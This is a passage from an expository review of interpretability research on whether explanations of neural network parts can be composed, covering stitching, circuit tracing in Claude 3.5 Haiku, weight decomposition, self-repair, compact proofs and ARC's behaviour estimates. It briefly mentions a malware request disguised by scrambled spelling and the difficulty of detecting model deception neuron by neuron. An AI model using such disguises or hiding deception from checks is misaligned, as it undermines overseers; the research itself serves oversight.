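*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that stitching has a direction, and requires a good stitch both ways before calling two representations functionally similar. That is a sensible minimum, but the colour and shape networks would also pass it at some layers, since the shape network's front also improved the colour network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to what each network ignores. A network that classifies by colour gives the same answer when the digit changes, and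 ordinary stitching doesn't check for this. The paper proposes a two-way compatibility test that accounts for it.

A successful stitch shows only that a linear map can turn the front's output into something the back can use for the task. To reuse an explanation, someone would also need to know that a description of one front fits the other, which stitching doesn't show.

### Looking for the parts of a task inside one network

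Stitching cuts a network between layers, but the parts that matter might run side by side through many layers. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for such parts in networks trained end to end on tasks that consist of two simpler ones. In one task, the network sees four images of two shapes each. In three, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the exception. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or compare each image with a stored template for the combination.

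To find out whether the network had learned the two rules separately or only a template, Lepori and colleagues froze the trained weights and searched for the smallest set of them that could judge "inside" alone. They then tested two predictions. If the rules were learned separately, the selected weights should do well when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and badly when it breaks the "touching" rule, and the rest of the network should show the reverse pattern once those weights are removed. If the network had learned only a template, performance would drop equally on both kinds of question.

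The second test matters because a search through millions of weights might assemble an "inside" detector that the network never used. Removing the weights the search selected shows whether the network depended on them. But the result depends on how the network was trained. The team left out dropout because it makes networks more resistant to losing parts, so networks trained with dropout might look less modular in this test.

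The study tested convolutional networks and a vision transformer on three combinations of rules about images, and BERT-Small, a small language model, on rules of grammatical agreement. Many of the networks had separate subnetworks for the simpler tasks, although training had rewarded only the combined answer. Most did not divide perfectly. Pretraining on general text gave the language models a more consistently compositional structure. These results are evidence that end-to-end training can produce separable parts without explicitly rewarding them. However, the tests don't show how the network combines the two answers, and a composable explanation needs to describe that connection.

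### Combining circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, went on to put parts together. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. For the string A B C, these include:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C |
| echo | A B C C |
| repeat | A B C A B C |
| reverse | C B A |
| swap | C B A |
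| shift | B C A |

Swap exchanges only the first and last symbols, so it differs from reverse on longer strings. For each operation, the team searched for a small set of neuron activations that reproduced the model's behaviour when they replaced each of the others with its average. They first tested the search on networks compiled from hand-written programs, where the right answer is known, and it recovered every neuron.

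The relationships between the circuits only partly matched those between the operations. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, and they contained most of the copy circuit. But the copy circuit couldn't repeat, although repeating a string is just copying it twice. The model apparently didn't reuse copying here in the way the definitions of the operations would suggest.

Mondorf and colleagues then took unions, keeping every activation that belonged to either of two circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task, but their union did it correctly 78% of the time. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33% accuracy on the shift task. Unions often did worse on tasks that one of their circuits could do alone. The reverse circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy and the swap circuit with 27%, while their union reached 45%.

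Unlike routines in ordinary software, these circuits share a residual stream, so adding one can damage another by changing the input to everything that reads from the stream. A union also restores some of the activations that the team had replaced, and the full model could already echo with more than 95% accuracy. The gains may therefore come from being closer to the full model, not from combining repeating and reversing into echoing. Comparing the union with a circuit padded to the same size with randomly chosen activations would help separate these explanations. Replacing the missing activations with zeros instead of averages also gave noticeably different circuits, so the parts depend partly on how researchers look for them.

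### A definition of decompositionality

Success in tests like these depends on how separating a network is defined. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed a definition with numerical limits. They divide a classifier into one component per class. Each component scores how well an input fits its class, and the highest score determines the predicted class. The division must meet three conditions.

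The combined components must agree with the original network on at least 90% of difficult inputs. The team defines these as the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins between the two highest scores. This test is stricter than comparing overall accuracy, because almost any version of a classifier gets the easy cases right.

The components must also use different units. For two components that use the sets of units S_i and S_j,

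overlap = |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|,

and this may not exceed 0.5 for any pair. Finally, each component must leave out at least 30% of the network. In the experiments, each left out half.

| Network, task and method | Disagreement on difficult inputs | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14, new method | 5.2% | 0.36 | yes |
| BERT-small, AG News, new method | 21.3% | 0.40 | no |
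| BERT-small, DBPedia-14, standard pruning | 1.0% | 0.99 | no |

DBPedia-14 sorts short texts into 14 categories, and AG News sorts news items into four. Agreement alone is not enough. In the last row, standard pruning preserved the answers almost perfectly, but it did so by giving every class practically the same subnetwork. Two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, failed every version of the test because either the components overlapped or the answers changed.

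Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be decomposed and vision models cannot. They have little evidence for such a broad conclusion, since decomposition succeeded in only one of two language tasks and they tested vision models on only one set of small photographs. They also note that DBPedia-14 and AG News differ in several ways besides the number of classes.

The limit on overlap also lets components share many units. Two components that each keep a random half of the units share about a quarter of the network and together cover about three quarters, so their overlap is 1/3. The largest overlap in the successful case was 0.36, so its components were about as distinct as random halves. Fourteen halves also add up to seven times as many units as the original network has. Splitting the network this way might still make it easier to check automatically, which was one aim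 of the work, but each component is nearly as hard for a person to understand as the whole network.

Errors in the parts can cancel out as well as grow. The worst component disagreed with the original on 51% of its difficult inputs, but the combined prediction disagreed on only 5%, because the other components compensated for its mistakes when the network picked the highest score.

All the methods so far assign weights or units to parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for parts among subspaces, which are sets of directions that can cut across many neurons. In a language model, for example, a sentence should lie near its paraphrase in one subspace, and near sentences with the same grammar but different words in another. If superposition is common, subspaces are a more promising place to look for parts than weights or units.

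### Many small networks inside a large one

A construction by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel shows how badly a search by neurons could go wrong. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), they asked how many small networks fit into one large network if each input needs only a few of them. Suppose the large network has D neurons per layer and each small one has d. If every small network gets its own neurons, D/d of them fit. But the large network has about D² weights between two layers, and a small network needs only about d². Counting weights suggests a limit of

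T ≈ D²/d²

small networks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With D = 10,000 and d = 10, that is a million instead of a thousand. The number that fits depends on the parameter count of the small networks, and not on how many neurons they have.

To get near this limit, the construction spreads each small neuron over several large ones, and each large neuron is shared by many small networks. The next layer recovers a small neuron's value by combining the large neurons that carry it. Other active small networks interfere with this value, so only a few may be active at once.

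Leakage matters more in deeper networks because errors can grow from layer to layer, as they do with the tent map. The original post got this wrong. In 2025, Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq reported in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that errors in its construction grow too much over several layers, and they changed the construction to control them. Interference still limits how many small networks can run at once and for how many layers.

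Like Telgarsky's sawtooth, this proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It still matters for interpreting the experiments above, because the large network is built from small networks and can be explained by composing them. Removing the neurons of one small network would damage many others, so anyone who tried it would conclude that the large network has no separable parts. A failed search for modules among neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network can't be explained by composition.

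### Skills that need broad training

That construction starts with finished small networks, but it may not be possible to train them one at a time. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this in *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), using tasks in which a network computes whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Some tasks involve a few bits, and others combine the bits of several simpler tasks.

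Networks trained only on a combined task could fail to learn it in a reasonable time, while networks trained on a broad mixture that included the simpler tasks learned it much faster. The combined task is harder to learn alone because its twelve bits have 4,096 possible patterns. Split into three groups of four bits, it has only 16 patterns per group, plus eight combinations of the three results. The simpler tasks teach the network these intermediate results, much as separate answers helped in the exclusive-or experiment that one of Furman's commenters recalled.

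This finding complicates the plan to build a large system by training and checking its modules one by one. A module for a difficult skill may need training on easier skills that belong to other modules, and the developers may not know which. The finding doesn't count against explaining the finished network by its parts. If anything, it supports doing so, because the network learned the hard skill by building on the easy ones. However, the tasks were artificial, and nobody knows how often language models' skills depend on one another so strictly.

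The same study also tested the reverse, cutting a narrow model out of a broad one. Pruning, or removing components, never separated the skills cleanly because they were often spread over components that also served other purposes. It could still give better results than distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

### Training a network so that its parts come apart

If ordinary training mixes the parts, developers can change the training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so there is less to describe.

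They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. First, one MLP neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The description covers both the parts and their connections, and the team checked it by ablation. This is about as close as anyone has come to a composable explanation in a trained language model, though the task is very small.

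The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To learn about dense models, the team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. By changing an interpretable feature in the sparse model and translating the change, they could alter the dense model's behaviour in the expected way. The results were preliminary. A bridge is also a kind of stitch, so a successful translation doesn't by itself prove that both models compute the answer in the same way.

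Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used a less demanding method at a much larger scale. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing one token at a time. They inserted a layer of concepts between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Training then rewarded the model for recognising these concepts as well as for predicting the text.

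Each token's score is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that the concepts don't capture. For example, if a medical concept contributes 2.1, a legal one −0.4 and the remainder 0.3, the score is 2.0. Removing the medical concept at this layer lowers the score to −0.1. Because the parts are added, there is no interaction between them to explain at this step.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in data and training. A better test compared models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made performance slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with computing power.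 Interpretability measures improved as the models got larger. Fits to small models also predicted Steerling-8B's loss on new text to within 0.11 nats. All these results come from the developer, which also chose the interpretability measures.

The sparse models can be traced from input to output, but only for small tasks in small models. Steerling-8B could be useful in practice, but its exact sum covers only the last step, after the transformer has produced the concepts. The sum doesn't explain how the transformer's layers work together. It also doesn't show which concepts an ordinary dense model uses, because Steerling-8B learned its own from labels that most models aren't trained on.

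## Assembling an explanation of a trained network from its parts

Gao's team and Guide Labs built models whose parts people could understand, but developers train most language models only to perform well. To explain one of these models, researchers have to find its parts after training and then work out how they fit together.

### Tracing one answer

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain one answer at a time. They start by replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of artificial neurons trained to imitate what the MLPs add to the residual stream. They call these neurons features. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the feature activations there and ŷ_ℓ the imitated MLP output, then

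a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards close imitation and penalises using many features at once. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7%.

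With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The two would probably match more often on ordinary text, because the test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose predictions differ this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. Wherever its output differs from the original's, they add an error node that supplies the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The corrected model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would make up the difference however bad the features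 were.

Another advantage of freezing is that the influences on a feature add up. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a target contributes 1.5. If another feature contributes −0.4 and an error node contributes 0.2, the target receives a total of 1.3. It becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold. Together, these contributions form an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token. The graph is a composable explanation of one answer, except that nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace them further back.

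In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for that word's initial in the correct position in the acronym, and these promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words in the original model, the features for its initial weakened, as the graph predicted.

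Full graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Automatic pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then group similar features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that an experienced reader usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it.

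Lindsey's team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one surprising case, Haiku had to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

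The method leaves some steps unexplained. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". This step is missing because the attention patterns were frozen, yet it is the central step of induction, which the earlier work on two-layer transformers had explained. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that a feature marked option B as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

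### Why the graphs do not add up

Each graph explains one answer, but even thousands of graphs may not together explain the model, because each describes a slightly different approximation of it, with its own error nodes and frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point. A straight line may fit well there, but a collection of such lines doesn't show how the curve bends between the points where they fit.

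The parts also change from prompt to prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore describe the same step without sharing a feature, and someone has to decide by hand that the steps are the same.

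One alternative is to skip the prompts and read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights. The direct connection from feature s to feature t is

V_st = (sum of what s writes to the layers before t) · (what t reads),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. This number is the same for every prompt. But many of these connections are interference weights, the unintended by-products of superposition, and they link even features that are never active on the same text. Among the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

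Weighting each connection by how the features behave on real text removes much of this interference. Ameisen and colleagues multiply V_st by the average of a_s·a_t, divided by the average of a_t. A connection of 0.8 then counts as 1.6 if s typically has an activation of 2 when t is active, and as zero if the two are never active together. This made the list for the game feature much easier to read. But the rule also hides inhibition. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known names suppress them. If the suppression always succeeds, the two kinds of feature are never active together, and the rule gives an important connection a value of zero. The direct weights also leave out every influence that passes through attention.

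The researchers did get a readable global picture for addition. They took the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the two paths in the graph for 36 + 59. So local explanations can be combined into a global one in a narrow domain where people can list every input. Even in this domain, the researchers mislabelled features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

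### How errors build up

Suppose we divide a model into 12 stages and replace each one with our description of it. If each replacement independently keeps 95% of the behaviour, the share that survives all 12 is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

To keep 95% overall, each description would have to keep about 99.6%. The same arithmetic gives the 18-layer model's 50% match if each of the 17 replaced MLPs independently keeps 96%.

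This calculation is too pessimistic if the descriptions fail on the same inputs. If all 12 are wrong on the same difficult 5% of cases, the combined explanation is still right on the other 95%. The calculation is also too pessimistic if the stages work in parallel. When 12 parts each supply a twelfth of the output and we describe each with 95% accuracy, the sum is also about 95% accurate. This case is realistic because many layers of a transformer make small, fairly independent additions to the residual stream. Later stages may also correct a mistake, or the mistake may be too small to change the chosen token.

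The estimate can also be too high. If the 12 failures all fall on different inputs, they affect 60% of inputs and leave only 40% unaffected. The result may be even worse if researchers measured each stage's 95% using the original model's activations, because in the chain each stage receives the output of the previous replacements, which may be unlike anything in the test. Cross-layer transcoders have this problem, since they learn from the original model's activations but have to run on their own.

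Measurements of the transcoders show that errors do accumulate across layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the replacement model corrected for a particular prompt, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). Over further layers the directions gradually drifted apart, and the sizes of the effects could differ greatly. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause this, because rescaling in the original model would limit the changes. A larger transcoder made the problem slightly worse, although it imitated the MLPs more accurately. As with products of Lipschitz constants, the accuracy of each layer doesn't determine the accuracy of the chain.

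Features that write to many layers reduce the number of links in which errors can build up. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when every layer had its own transcoder. But fewer steps can also make the explanation less faithful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so it no longer showed this interaction.

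### Splitting the weights

Transcoders replace the model's own machinery with different machinery. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divide the model's actual weights. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction v and adds a corresponding amount of another direction u. The small remainder Δ makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

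The method aims to find subcomponents of which only a few matter on any given input. A second neural network, trained along with them, gives each subcomponent c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m_c chosen anywhere from g_c to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be left unchanged, scaled down by any amount or removed. The model's output should hardly change, whichever values of m_c are chosen.

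Training adjusts the subcomponents to keep the total of five penalties low:

- the change in the output when the multipliers m_c are random
- the change when a search picks the most damaging multipliers it can find
- the amount of importance assigned on each input
- an extra charge for subcomponents that matter on many inputs, which favours specialised ones
- the size of the remainder Δ

Unlike its predecessor, this method searches for damaging multipliers. Without this search, a subcomponent could look unnecessary only because another one cancels it. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so the method has to treat both as important.

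Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that encode the input tokens and produce the final scores. They divided the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) mattered at a given token.

When only the important subcomponents were active, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 nats to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance, so it typically gave the right token about three quarters of the probability that the original did. The original had reached that level of error after 8 to 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents miss much of what the model learned later. The model also withstood only a moderate search for damaging multipliers. The divergence between its predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 search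 steps and 25 after 160, when the two sets of predictions had almost nothing in common. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they haven't settled how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

The researchers write that their short descriptions "should aggregate appropriately into more global descriptions" of what the network has learned. This is plausible for two reasons. Every explanation draws on the same 9,972 subcomponents, whereas each attribution graph has its own error nodes and frozen attention. The number of subcomponents in use also stayed about the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with between half and four times as many available, while transcoders given more features kept splitting them into narrower ones.

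An explanation of attention also becomes easier to assemble. An attention head scores pairs of tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. If both are sums of subcomponents, their product is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from each matrix. The model's second attention layer used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs, a long list but one that a person could work through. Most of these subcomponents spanned several heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have split them up.

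The subcomponents sum to the model's weights, but nonlinear steps between the matrices prevent their effects from summing to its behaviour. An explanation must therefore also describe how one layer's subcomponents influence the next layer's, and the circuits that Braun and colleagues traced concern particular inputs. A second neural network, which nobody has explained, is also used to select the subcomponents that matter. The best evidence that the method yields usable knowledge is that the team changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing its weights by hand. Nobody knows whether the descriptions could be combined to explain a model a thousand times larger.

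### When other parts cover for a missing one

Most of these methods rely on ablation at some point, and ablation can mislead because of self-repair. When an earlier part of the network is removed, a later part may compensate for some of the loss within the same forward pass, without any retraining.

Suppose head A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later head B adds 3, but only if the answer isn't already in the residual stream.

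| Heads removed | Score of the right answer | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

Someone who removes one head at a time would conclude that A hardly matters and B doesn't matter at all. The two separate effects add up to 1, but removing both heads together has an effect of 4.

Compensation can also happen without a dedicated backup. Removing a head that writes a large vector can make the stream shorter, and the next rescaling step then enlarges everything that remains. A late part that lowers the scores of confident predictions can have a similar effect. Suppose the earlier parts give an answer a score of 6 and a late part removes half, leaving 3. If we remove a head that supplied 4 of the 6, the earlier parts give only 2 and the late part removes 1, leaving 1. The final score falls by 2, so the head appears to have contributed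 2 rather than 4. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features in Haiku that make the token the model is about to produce less likely, such as "Austin" in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suspect, but aren't sure, that these features regulate confidence.

They also found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, some features promote "basketball" because of Jordan, and others promote sports in general because the prompt contains the word "sport". As with self-repair, the answer may survive the ablation of either path. The difference is that each path here contributes whether or not the other is there.

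Researchers could remove parts in combination, but 20 heads have more than a million combinations. Random and adversarial ablations, like those of Braun and colleagues, sample from these. Researchers could also hold the later parts at their original values while removing the earlier one. In the example, this shows A's full effect of 4 but hides the backup. Someone who then removed A to stop a harmful behaviour would find most of it still there. An explanation meant to predict the results of such changes has to include what B would do if A were missing, even though B does nothing when the model runs normally.

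### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter test than ablation. They use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Such a bound can be proved without understanding the model by running it on every possible input, but the proof is extremely long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee.

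They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to give the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.9% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Given only 19 and 20, it would place about 77% of its attention on 20.

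Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. Anything the explanation leaves out is given its worst possible value, whereas an ordinary ablation would replace it with zero or an average.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the division into three paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
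| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with shared inputs handled separately | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention produces weighted averages, so a mixed case lies between simpler ones. If the model is right on all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences with four. This leaves only about 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers to consider. The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, but they have to assume the worst case for more of the details.

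The last two rows of the table differ in how they join the parts. Suppose the score is f + g, and both terms depend on the same number y. If y is small, f is 5 and g is −5, and if y is large, f is −5 and g is 5. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases of f and g gives −10, which would require y to be both large and small. Moving the part of g that depends only on y into the calculation for f avoids this. In the experiment, such a step doubled the guarantee without improving the description of either part.

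The hardest problem was noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very simple, with a main pattern about 600 times as strong as the next. Each matrix also has a main pattern, plus a small, apparently random remainder. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, if four factors are each off by up to 10%, their product can be off by up to 46%. In reality the remainders mostly don't reinforce each other, but the researchers had no short proof of this that avoided multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that often there is no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers.

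A guarantee can therefore be weak even when the model is good and the account of its main mechanism is correct, simply because nobody can rule out that the unexplained parts combine badly. Still, among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fitted the simplified description more closely, so the method measures something about the quality of an explanation.

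*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to MLPs, using the network that adds numbers by treating them as angles. Nanda's analysis had described the algorithm but not how the MLP carries out its part. The paper interprets the MLP as performing numerical integration, approximating an area by adding up values at many points, and supports this interpretation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. The models studied so far are tiny, and for a language model it is also difficult to state what a correct answer is for every input.

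### Estimating behaviour without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case estimates might avoid the noise problem that defeats worst-case proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to develop such estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay in which one ARC researcher gives only his own views, describes the aim as calculating from a network's weights how often it will do something, without extrapolating from examples of its behaviour. If a model causes a disaster on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of including such an input.

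The essay illustrates the difference with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 random numbers have a total score of 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers average zero. That assumption could be wrong, but ARC thinks there should then be a reason that someone could find and add to the estimate.

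For neural networks, the main technique is to pass statistics from layer to layer. For example, if an input x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the units relu(x) and relu(−x) each have a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If the next layer adds them, their sum has a mean of 0.80. Treating the units as independent would give the sum a variance of 0.68, but the true value is 0.36, because the two are never positive together. The estimate therefore has to track how the units vary together, as well as statistics for each unit. Tracking more statistics usually makes it more accurate. For MLPs with random weights, ARC reports an algorithm that reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

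The essay describes the problem of joining parts as one of conspiracy. Checking neurons one at a time would miss deception, as with Wentworth's logic gates, because deception depends on how the neurons interact. ARC therefore looks for pieces that are simple and whose errors are unrelated to one another.

Trained networks are harder than random ones because training creates relationships between the weights that these estimates don't account for. ARC hopes to detect such structure as it forms during training and include it in the estimate. ARC acknowledges in the essay that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign.

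### Analysing all the layers together

If the trouble comes from simplifying each layer before joining them, joining them first might help. This is difficult in an ordinary network because the nonlinear steps keep the layers from combining into one manageable formula. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces χ-nets, a type of network in which it is possible. Each unit in a χ-net multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, as in (2x + 1)(y + 3). Chaining such units only produces longer polynomials, so researchers can treat the whole network as a single mathematical object.

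A three-layer χ-net trained to recognise digits in greyscale photographs of house numbers has 256 dimensions at each interface, called a bond. Two analyses measured how many of these dimensions the network effectively uses, counting strong directions more than weak ones. One analysed each layer's weights separately, using a standard method called singular value decomposition, and the other took the whole network into account.

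| Interface | Each layer separately | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The separate analysis missed the simple structure because it doesn't measure which of a layer's outputs matter later. Suppose a layer produces 100 numbers of similar size, and the next layer multiplies 98 of them by 0.001. The first layer appears to need 100 dimensions when analysed alone, but the two layers together need about two. To find such cases, the whole-network method starts at the input and rewrites each layer in turn so that it doesn't stretch anything, moving all the stretching into the final step. It then works back from the output, calculating how much each direction at each interface affects the result.

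This also showed that the first two layers mostly compute weighted sums. Every layer receives a constant 1 along with its other inputs, and multiplying by this constant leaves a plain weighted sum. About 90% of the connection strength in the first two layers involved the constant. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's important directions back to the image, where they looked like typical digits.

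The numbers in the right-hand column partly reflect the constant, which dominates the early interfaces. Without it, the effective count is about 14 throughout. The weaker directions, which the effective count mostly leaves out, also contribute something. The network kept its accuracy when the researchers removed about 70% of the dimensions, but it lost a little when they removed 90%, which still left about 26 of the 256.

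Dooms and colleagues present the result as preliminary. It comes from one small network on an easy task, where the χ-net reached 85.4% accuracy and a comparable ReLU network 87.3%. The method doesn't apply to attention or to the MLPs of existing language models, and the researchers expect deeper networks to contain interactions that are harder to read. The memory required also grows with the cube of the width, from about 17 million numbers at 256 dimensions to about 69 billion at 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B.
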